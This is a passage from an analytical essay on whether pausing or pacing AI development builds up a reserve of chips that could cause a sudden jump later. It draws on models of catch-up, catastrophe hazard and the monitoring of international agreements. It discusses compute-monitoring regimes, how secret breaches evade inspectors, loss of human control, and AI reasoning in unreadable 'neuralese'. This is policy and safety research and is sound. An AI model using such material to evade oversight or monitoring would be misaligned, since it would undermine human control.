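A pause lasting years differs from a shorter one because growth compounds. The table compares the 4.6-fold rate with the threefold growth of the world's chip stock in 2025, and with a case in which yearly spending stays at its 2025 level while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.

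| Growth during the pause | After 11 days | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold a year | 5% more | 4.6 times | 97 times |
| Threefold a year | 3% more | 3 times | 27 times |
| Flat spending, better chips | 3% more | 1.9 times | 4.5 times |

The 97-fold figure is very unlikely. It assumes that the growth of one exceptional year continues for three more, and it measures the capacity to run agents, which has benefited especially from newer chips. Growth that fast would also be extremely expensive. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining even fourfold annual growth across the whole industry would require capital spending to more than double each year, from around $1 trillion in 2027. Local opposition could also slow construction. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that US voters rejected data centres in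 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and cites an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause in data centre construction.

The flat-spending case is more cautious but still leaves 4.5 times as much computing power after three years, because the industry keeps adding chips faster than old ones wear out. It assumes that nobody retires any chips and that customers for existing AI services continue to pay for about as many new chips each year as in 2025. If a pause frightened investors, spending could fall below that level, and the reserve would be smaller. Most of the added chips would also be serving customers when the pause ended, so developers would face the same contracts and scattered sites as now, though they would have many more chips to draw on.

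## Arguments over whether a pause stores up a jump

A stock of chips that grew 4.5-fold during a three-year pause would not by itself make AI leap forward when the pause ended. In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman gave two conditions for a leap. The limit on training has to end suddenly, or somebody has to evade it, and developers then have to be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it, rather than just resume at their old pace. People who disagree about pauses often differ on how likely these conditions are, but many also have different kinds of pause in mind.

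### How a limit could end

Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling on training compute could end suddenly. The law might expire without being extended, or developers might meet a condition for lifting the ceiling. A government might repeal the law because opinion about AI's dangers had changed, or because a rival country had made a frightening advance. A court might strike it down. Stein-Perlman considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advised lawmakers to plan for what comes after a ceiling, for instance by raising it gradually.

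A gradual release could take years. If hardware allowed training runs to grow threefold a year, then after three years developers could train with 27 times as much compute as the ceiling permitted. A ceiling that then rose tenfold a year would need another two years and nine months to catch up, because the compute available would still be growing. Until then, companies would own chips that they could not use for their largest runs, and would have good reason to lobby for a faster release.

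Evasion would produce a different kind of jump, because only the evader would benefit. Inspectors can find a training run of 10²⁶ operations much more easily than one of 10²⁰, and any fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as the total supply of computing power grows. A limit in one country might also push companies to move abroad or cause them to fall behind foreign rivals.

### Learning one step at a time

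Catching up is hard because developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Nobody knows how much better, but earlier cases suggest that the difference could be large. In one, Coates and colleagues' biggest network did worse than a smaller one. In another, following the 2020 rule for dividing a budget between model size and data wasted little compute on small models but a great deal on large ones. Developers discover such mistakes by training larger models, which a cap forbids.

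Suppose a pause ends when there is enough hardware for training runs a hundred times larger than the cap. A developer that scales up tenfold at a time, and spends six months training and studying each model, would need a year to use it all. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the same increase would take almost three years. Progress would be much faster than usual, but not instantaneous.

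Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to more AI progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for larger training runs. They also attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause weakens all these effects, so full catch-up is even less realistic than if only experience were lost. How much they weaken depends on what the pause covers. If companies can keep selling existing models, they still get revenue and data. If they can keep training but not release the results, they still learn how to build stronger models.

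AI's effect on research has become much more important since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Developers therefore lose more from a pause, but AI's ability to do research could also help them catch up afterwards. A company that came out of a pause with several times as many chips could run several times as many AI researchers. Stein-Perlman treated feedback from AI to AI research as a reason to expect less catch-up, but if existing models are already good researchers, some of that feedback would be available as soon as the pause ended.

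### The case for starting early

The oldest argument against waiting is that developers should build advanced AI while hardware is scarce, so that progress stays gradual. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for the company to move fast, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

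One reply on the page is that a gradual increase in intelligence can still have abrupt effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but very quick by evolutionary ones, and other animals could not adapt to it. An AI that took up much of the world's hardware might find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon a thousand smarter AIs could run on the same hardware. There is plenty of room for such savings, since a large data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Another reply is that training a model leaves a surplus of chips for inference with or without a pause.

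These are good reasons to doubt that starting early guarantees gradual progress. They don't show that a pause would be harmless, because an AI that found a thousandfold saving in computing power would be even more dangerous if more chips were available when it arrived.

The page also calls Altman's argument a hollow excuse, because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That may be evidence about his motives, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about hardware that nobody is using for the smartest AI. Chips that OpenAI keeps busy don't create an overhang, but they do add to the stock that a later breakthrough could draw on, so the building program undermines at least part of Altman's stated reason for hurrying.

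### The case that pauses make things worse

Other critics accept that slowing AI might be desirable but think that a poorly designed pause would backfire. *We're not ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve algorithms, refine finished models and expand their hardware. The ban might collapse because it didn't cover a new training method, because developers adopted protective measures that looked good but were inadequate, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast, and countries could race each other more intensely than they would have without the ban.

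*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists the same danger among more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Bostrom writes that if hardware and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, a massive overhang of either or both could cause explosive advances afterwards. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can control it any longer.

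Recent trends give a rough idea of how soon small machines could train models that now need 100,000 H100s. If price-performance grew 49% a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, then in about six years hardware that cost as much as 16 H100s do now could train such a model just as fast. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about four years. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, and today's models are not the superintelligence that worries Bostrom. But a pause that lasted decades and did not restrict research could well end the way he describes.

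Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely an overhang is, and his main proposal could create one. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best policy is to develop human-level AI quickly, then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely while researchers make the finished system safer. Chips would keep accumulating meanwhile. If the stock grew threefold in a year, a system released after a one-year delay could run on three times as many chips as on the day it was ready. This resembles the surplus that Shulman and Sandberg expected from late software, except that the delay would be deliberate.

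### Multiplying the gains

Some people who expect a jump multiply several kinds of growth together. In one calculation for a three-year pause, three new generations of chips each give four times as much computing power per dollar, a 64-fold gain. Algorithms improve at least as fast, which adds another factor of 64. The amount companies are willing to spend on a single run also doubles each year, an eightfold increase over three years. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 32,000.

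That figure greatly overestimates the jump. Epoch AI's recent trend in price-performance gives a 3.3-fold gain over three years, not 64-fold. The calculation also assumes nobody could use better algorithms until the pause ended. Under a cap on the largest training runs, developers would use those algorithms in the models they were still allowed to train. People would see the improvement year by year, and only the extra compute would be new when the cap ended.

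The compute gain would then be 3.3 times 8, or about 26-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is about two years' worth of growth. If companies didn't raise their spending on the largest runs, the gain would be only 3.3-fold, or about nine months' worth. The effect could be larger if researchers had found methods that work much better at large scale, and smaller if developers couldn't use so much extra compute well. Still, a jump of one or two years would be a serious concern if AI systems were already close to being dangerous.

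### Would the chips still arrive?

Critics of the overhang argument, such as Heninger, expect a pause to reduce the money, people and new chips that a jump would depend on. They add that much of the work of improving AI has to be done in sequence, so it might take developers nearly as long after a pause as without one. A jump would be much more plausible if a pause held back only one input while everything else continued at full speed.

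In 2023 some of these critics pointed to a shortage of AI chips. They argued that manufacturers had been too cautious to meet demand during a boom and would be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. Their opponents replied that the shortage might reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build, or a dominant seller's interest in keeping supply tight. If physical limits were the cause, a pause would give factories time to catch up. Opponents also noted that companies had already committed money to several years of chip development, and that students would avoid the field only if they expected a long pause.

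The evidence from 2026 supports one important claim by the opponents, that most AI chips don't train frontier models. A cap on large runs would leave demand for the other chips in place. But some of today's spending is a bet on much better models, and investors would probably reconsider it if a law ruled those models out for years. Amazon orders servers only a few months ahead, so orders could fall quickly. Growth between zero and today's rate therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

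### What the extra time is worth

A pause might still be worthwhile even if a jump followed. Its direct effect is to delay dangerous AI, and critics of the overhang argument say that anyone who thinks a side effect outweighs that delay has to show why. If developers would otherwise have built superintelligence within two years, a three-year pause would give everyone more time before it arrived.

A pause might leave people with less time to work with advanced models. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable just before dangerous models arrive, when researchers can study powerful systems and see the dangers more clearly. Suppose developers would normally take two years to go from today's models to dangerous ones, but only one year after a three-year pause. Safety researchers would gain three years with today's models and lose one of their two years with steadily stronger ones. The pause is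 worthwhile if those three years are worth more than the lost year. If development after the pause still took two years, researchers would lose nothing.

Researchers therefore lose much of this valuable time only if a pause ends in very rapid progress that uses up the stored hardware within months. Critics of the overhang argument think this is unlikely, for the same reasons they doubt catch-up in general.

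Time spent studying existing models is probably more useful now than when this debate began. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because trying to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) with the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the overhang objection to a pause is weaker than it was, though Amodei himself argues for slower progress, not a halt.

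### Three kinds of pause

People who argue about "a pause" may mean a cap on the largest training runs, a halt to all AI research, or a halt to the production of AI chips. Different things would accumulate under each.

| | Cap on the largest runs | Halt to all AI research | Halt to chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Grows, because customers still use existing models | Grows if companies can still sell existing models | Shrinks as chips wear out |
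| Training methods | Improve, but only in small tests | Stop improving, except in secret projects | Keep improving |
| Experience with larger models | Stops | Stops | Grows as far as existing chips allow |
| Unused at the end | Chips, and methods that nobody has tried at full scale | Chips | Little except new chip designs |

A cap on the largest training runs is the easiest kind of pause to imagine a government adopting, and the most likely to store up a jump. As Stein-Perlman warned in the AI Impacts post, a leading company that can't train anything bigger loses its head start while others catch up to the cap. More companies would then be ready to race when the cap ended. A cap might also lead researchers to methods that need less compute, and these could be harder to understand or make safe than today's language models.

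A halt to all research would be harder to enforce, but the jump when it ended would be smaller. Developers would return to more chips and could scale up their existing methods, but they would have no new ideas saved up to apply at the same time.

If chip production were stopped instead, developers could keep using every chip they had, so lifting the ban would not suddenly give them more. New supply would return slowly, since an advanced factory takes four to five years to build, and even an idle one would need staff and suppliers again. This is why some people who worry about overhang would rather restrict chip factories than training. But a halt would do little at first, because the existing stock of chips is already far larger than any one training run needs, and better methods would keep making those chips more useful.

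A government could also let companies keep all their chips but restrict how they use them. In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed, as its simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute for inference. Companies would still earn revenue and have reason to buy more chips, so this would do less economic damage than most pauses but leave more compute available for improving models if the rule ended suddenly.

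### An agreement to monitor every large cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for dealing with chips as well as training. Written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is well below today's frontier, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

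Owners would keep their existing chips and could still run existing models. Intelligence agencies and police would locate the chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. The coalition would later try to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

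Factories would keep making new chips, but the coalition would track the chips from production so that nobody could smuggle them out of the monitoring system. Tracking is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them.

The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds fairly well. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and more than six years to perform 10²⁴. But the limit would become less effective if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after about two and a half years a single H100 could achieve what 16 can now, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

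This is their main reason for also banning research that would make AI more capable in general. They add that some advances, such as the Transformer, come with little warning. By the same estimate, the Transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. They also say that a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, and would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the forbidden research. Barnett, who co-wrote the plan, had separately found that caps on compute would probably not dramatically slow the invention of new methods, which supports a direct ban on the research if the aim is to stop new methods.

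The plan stops progress in methods but lets hardware grow, so it could leave a very large reserve of computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that existing chips would shorten the time a country needed to build dangerous AI after breaking the agreement. A country that took over a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of Anthropic's main campus, could complete a training run a hundred times the legal limit in about eight days. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan to keep the benefits of existing AI and to make agreement more likely. They rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout.

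The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would have no fixed expiry date. Governments might lift it only after years of success in alignment research, with strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. That would avoid the sudden free-for-all that critics of pauses fear. But they admit that the agreement could fail, for example if leaders came to fear a secret project elsewhere and decided to build superintelligence first. Such a collapse would meet Stein-Perlman's condition of a sudden end, and governments would know exactly where all the chips were when it happened.

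Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want to restrict hardware. Bostrom summarizes their position as a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. A ban on infrastructure could mean anything from monitoring data centres to shutting them down. Scher and colleagues thank Soares for comments on their draft, which proposes keeping existing chips in use. The website's page on overhang mainly argues against racing ahead and has no plan for chips.

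### Pacing instead of pausing

By late 2026 much of the discussion had moved from pausing to "pacing", which means slowing AI progress without stopping it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but that choosing a manageable speed might not be, although nobody has settled how to do it. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

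Amodei's proposals would store up little unused computing power in the short term. Parekh reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic's computing power grew 3- to 4.6-fold a year, it would grow 13% to 19% in six weeks. Over 90 days it would grow 31% to 46%, but the 90-day wait would restrict how companies use a finished model and would not leave their chips idle.

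Pacing could still build up a reserve over several years. If hardware allowed training runs to grow threefold a year but the rules allowed only twofold, then after three years developers could train with 3.4 times as much compute as the rules permitted, compared with 27 times after a complete halt. The possible jump would be much smaller, but developers would be more likely to catch up if the limits suddenly disappeared, because they would have kept learning from larger models.

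Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow progress by limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this and 19% to serve customers. The rule would move most of that 64% to customers and safety work, and auditors would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

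When such a cap ended, a company like the one in their example could immediately more than quadruple the compute it spends on research without buying more chips. Research would return to its earlier speed, or go faster if the company had added chips during the cap, but the company would not recover the work it lost while its chips were serving customers.

Amodei would restrict chips mainly by keeping them out of China. He supports export controls and, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), three bills before Congress called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. American companies would keep their existing chips and new ones. A reserve could still build up under these controls, but they influence who would hold it. If both countries slowed down and the arrangement then failed, the United States would have far more hardware ready to use.

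Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

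That plan could produce a sudden restart, but probably not a large reserve of chips. If the stock of chips were tripling each year and talks failed after six months, it would have grown by about 73%. The more serious harm would be to the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. American developers might then feel they had to use every available chip at once, which would make it hard to keep the resumption as slow as Lifland wants.

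## Models of progress after a pause

How far developers catch up after a pause depends on how much hardware they gain during it and how much faster that hardware lets them work. The economist Li Gan published two mathematical models of this effect in November 2026, which estimate dates and probabilities. In his main example, a one-year pause delays the end of a critical stage of AI development by only about five months, because developers restart with four times as much compute. The models can't test such assumptions, and Gan took several of the most important numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which has its own plan for a slowdown.

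### A laboratory with growing compute

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the stage between an AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project expects this stage to take 18 months at full speed. Gan measures capability with an index F, which rises from 0 to 1 over the stage. The laboratory's compute K grows exponentially:

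K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Here t is the time in months, K₀ is the compute at the start and G is the monthly growth rate. In the example, compute doubles every six months. The laboratory divides it among customers, safety research and capability research, and x is the share for capability research, which is half at full speed. Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The function φ(F) describes how productive research is with AI of capability F. In the example, φ rises tenfold over the stage because better AI helps to build its successors. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan sets ε at one half, so a laboratory needs four times as much compute to work twice as fast.

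Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end. At full speed, the laboratory takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and three more months to complete it.

### How much time the laboratory recovers

If x stays constant, the quantity (xK)^ε, which Gan calls research capacity, grows at the rate γ = εG. In the example it doubles every 12 months. Dividing the equation for capability by φ(F) gives

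dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt) dt

The left side depends only on capability, so getting from one level to another takes a fixed total of research capacity over time. A laboratory with more compute reaches that total sooner.

Suppose the laboratory pauses in month z for δ months. Let t₀ be the month in which it would have reached some later level without the pause, and t_p the month in which it reaches that level with the pause. It needs the same total capacity in both cases, so integrating and cancelling the common factors gives

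e^(γt_p) − e^(γ(z+δ)) = e^(γt₀) − e^(γz)

which rearranges to

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

The function φ has dropped out, so once the full-speed dates are fixed, the delay does not depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

For a 12-month pause at the start, z is 0 and δ is 12. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12), and C is 2 − 1 = 1. Without a pause, the stage ends in month 18, when 2^(18/12) is about 2.83. With the pause, it ends when 2^(t/12) reaches 3.83, at about month 23.2. The pause delays the last milestone by about 5.2 months, and development after the pause takes about 11.2 months instead of 18.

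With full catch-up, the laboratory would still finish in month 18, six months after restarting, and with no catch-up it would finish in month 30. Gan's laboratory recovers 6.8 of the 12 lost months, which fits Stein-Perlman's guess that the real outcome lies between these extremes. When the pause ends, it restarts from the level where it stopped and works at twice its original speed, so its delay shrinks from 12 months to about six by the halfway point and 5.2 at the end.

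This result depends heavily on what happens to the supply of chips. If compute has grown R-fold by the end of a pause at the start and then returns to its usual growth, development after the pause takes

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√R) months

The table applies this to pauses of one and three years. The middle case for each uses the earlier estimate of how much the world's chip stock would grow if yearly spending stayed at its 2025 level.

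| Pause | Growth in compute during the pause | Development after the pause (months) | Delay to the last milestone (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | None | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| One year | 1.9-fold (flat spending) | 14.6 | 8.6 |
| One year | 4-fold (Gan's rate) | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Three years | None | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Three years | 4.5-fold (flat spending) | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| Three years | 64-fold (Gan's rate) | 3.6 | 21.6 |

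At Gan's rate of growth, a three-year pause would lead to 18 months of development being completed in less than four months. That is close to what critics of pauses fear, although the last milestone would still arrive almost two years late. With flat spending, development after the pause would be less than twice as fast as normal. The length of the stage also matters. If it took 36 months at full speed, a one-year pause at the start would delay its end by only two months.

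Gan's equation leaves out several things that could change these numbers. In the equation, methods improve only when capability does, so the laboratory restarts with no new ideas to apply. It might have some after a cap that allowed small experiments, so this omission understates catch-up. But the laboratory in the equation also keeps all its staff and can fully use its new chips at once, without the practice that developers normally get from scaling up in stages. These simplifications overstate catch-up, probably by much more in the 64-fold case than in the 4-fold one.

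### Why an early pause lowers the risk and a late one raises it

Faster progress after a pause sounds more dangerous, but in Gan's example it makes an early pause safer. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly danger of operating an AI of a given capability, so it adds up with time. Step hazard is the danger of building a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet, so it adds up with progress. The total danger per month is

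λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding up λ over the whole stage gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The AI Futures Project puts this probability at 75% at full speed, or a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Many people would choose a lower number. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, though for a broader question. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range.

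Gan isolates the effect of catch-up by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. A pause then adds risk because the laboratory spends extra months with the AI it already has, but reduces risk because the laboratory later passes through the more dangerous levels faster. Step hazard stays the same because the laboratory still has to pass through the same levels.

A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first AI is not very dangerous, while the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. A late pause can raise the probability, because the laboratory waits a year with a much more dangerous AI. A pause that starts in month 12.8 leaves the probability unchanged, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

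A permanent slowdown is worse than an early pause in this case. If the laboratory cuts its research share enough that the stage takes 30 months, it spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the probability rises by 5.4 points.

The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed. In Gan's equation, a laboratory that advances twice as fast faces twice as much step hazard per month for half as many months, so its total step hazard is the same. Gan credits Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2026 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* with the point that danger might rise more than in proportion to speed, in which case catching up could add risk.

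Suppose we change Gan's example so that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard. After a 12-month pause at the start, the laboratory passes each level 35% to 100% faster than it otherwise would, which would add about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard. That is more than the pause removes, so the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 78%. This is plausible because people who test and monitor AI have less time to notice a problem when each new model arrives sooner. But nobody has measured how the hazard depends on speed, so we can't tell from the model whether catch-up is dangerous.

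### Giving up catch-up for safety

The effects are much larger if safety research works. Gan estimates its productivity from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a strict system of outside risk assessment would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan interprets this to mean that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

In this version, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, reduces the probability from 75% to 15%. After the pause, the laboratory deliberately returns to its original speed, which Gan calls a replay, so every milestone arrives a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, it needs only an eighth of it for capability research rather than half. If the laboratory instead pauses six weeks into the stage and then uses its usual half of compute for capability research, it catches up, and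 the probability is 20%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research done during the pause, and choosing not to catch up adds a little more.

The laboratory can go further and put all its compute into safety during the pause, and all its spare compute during the replay. The probability then falls to 2%. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have had.

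Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay. Delay matters because a rival country could catch up with a halted leader, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take about a year. Without any safety research, the final AI in Gan's example would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the limit allows. Closing that gap would take at least 17.2 months even if all compute went to safety, and the regulator has 30 months (the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12). Safety research therefore has to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes for any rule to keep both promises, and nobody knows whether it is.

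### Time to answer a secret breach

Growing compute also makes an agreement between rivals harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that both pause, one six months behind the other. The follower normally advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. This learning supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag.

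If the follower secretly resumes work after one year of the joint pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and respond. Inspectors who compared the two countries' best AI systems would see the same gap throughout, even though the follower would have four times as much compute after one year and 16 times as much after two.

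Gan then works out when monitoring can still deter a breach. In the example, a successful secret breach is worth 3.2 to a country, a joint pause 2.5 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors detect a breach at an average rate of m per month and have w months to do it, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught cheating ends up in an open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when

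m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383/w

A shorter response time requires more monitoring, which costs each country 27m. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That much monitoring allows a response time of 6.9 months at best, so the agreement can last only until the follower's catch-up time falls to that level, 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. An agreement that also committed the follower to the leader's level of safety research could last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

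These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. With the much higher risks from his main scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather ignore a breach, so its threat to resume development would not deter anyone.

Gan also assumes that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in his example, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first, 3.6 months after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. Agreements between closely matched rivals are more fragile. If a 12-month lead is decisive between equals, an agreement can last 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is enough, an agreement can't start at all.

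The general conclusion is more reliable than the dates. As long as chips keep accumulating, inspectors need to find a breach sooner each year, even if neither country's AI has improved.

### Plan A: more chips, slower software

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. By Gan's account, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. They declare their compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

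The plan slows software progress and lets hardware grow, while a halt to chip production would do the reverse. More computing power lets developers use very large models that reason in text people can read and check. More efficient software might reason in neuralese, strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Companies may still study new algorithms, but they must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

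Compute grows more slowly in Plan A's later years than in Gan's example, so the events in Gan's model would take longer under the plan. By month 18.9 of Gan's pause, compute has grown about ninefold. Under Plan A, the same growth would take nearly five years from 2035, roughly the length of the final pause. The comparison is rough because Gan's countries stop at a much earlier stage of AI. It may also overstate how long an agreement would last, since Gan's agreements are shorter between equals and China nearly catches up with the United States under Plan A.

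### How much faster an intelligence explosion would be

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, supports the plan's general aim but argues that if the agreement broke down, the accumulated chips would make an intelligence explosion far faster than it would have been with no agreement. It compares the chips to flammable structures in the path of a fire.

The argument starts from the plan's own figures for hardware. Compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year from 2030 until about the end of 2033, and then by 0.1 to 0.3 a year until 2040. Three years at 0.7 come to about two powers of ten, so compute is roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. Another year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add almost two more, which makes about 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times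 as fast:

2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600 times as fast

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for the slow years. The speed-up would be about 240-fold at 0.1 powers of ten a year and about 1,600-fold at 0.3.

Forethought attributes the fivefold figure to the AI Futures Project. It quotes the plan's supplement on hardware growth but gives no quotation or reference for the fivefold figure, which matters just as much. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that the plan's model of capability progress is in a separate supplement on takeoff. Without a reference, the fivefold figure is best treated as Forethought's account of the AI Futures Project's view.

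Other assumptions give very different results. If each tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, speed grows as compute to the power of 0.7. Gan's square root gives only a 3.2-fold speed-up per tenfold increase, or 10-fold by 2033 and 100-fold by 2040. The equation that Tadepalli borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, whom the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists among the plan's authors, gives a 2.8-fold speed-up with a fixed workforce, but a tenfold one if AIs do all the work and their number grows with the compute. Fivefold is a reasonable guess because it lies between these results, but raising it to the fourth power makes the uncertainty enormous.

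A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out, as Sandberg had, that some work is sequential, so more chips won't shorten a week's wait for the result of an experiment. If such waits account for 5% of a one-year intelligence explosion, or about 18 days, and chips speed up everything else 25-fold, the total would fall to about 32 days. A 600-fold speed-up would bring it to about 19. The objection makes an explosion within a day implausible, but one lasting three weeks would still leave governments very little time.

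A country that broke the agreement could start using all the algorithms that the consortium had published and banned, as well as the reserve of chips. By the 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough hardware to try this. Fear of cheating could itself end the agreement, because a government that expected a rival to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%, the stored chips could make things much worse.

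### Destroying the chips after a breach

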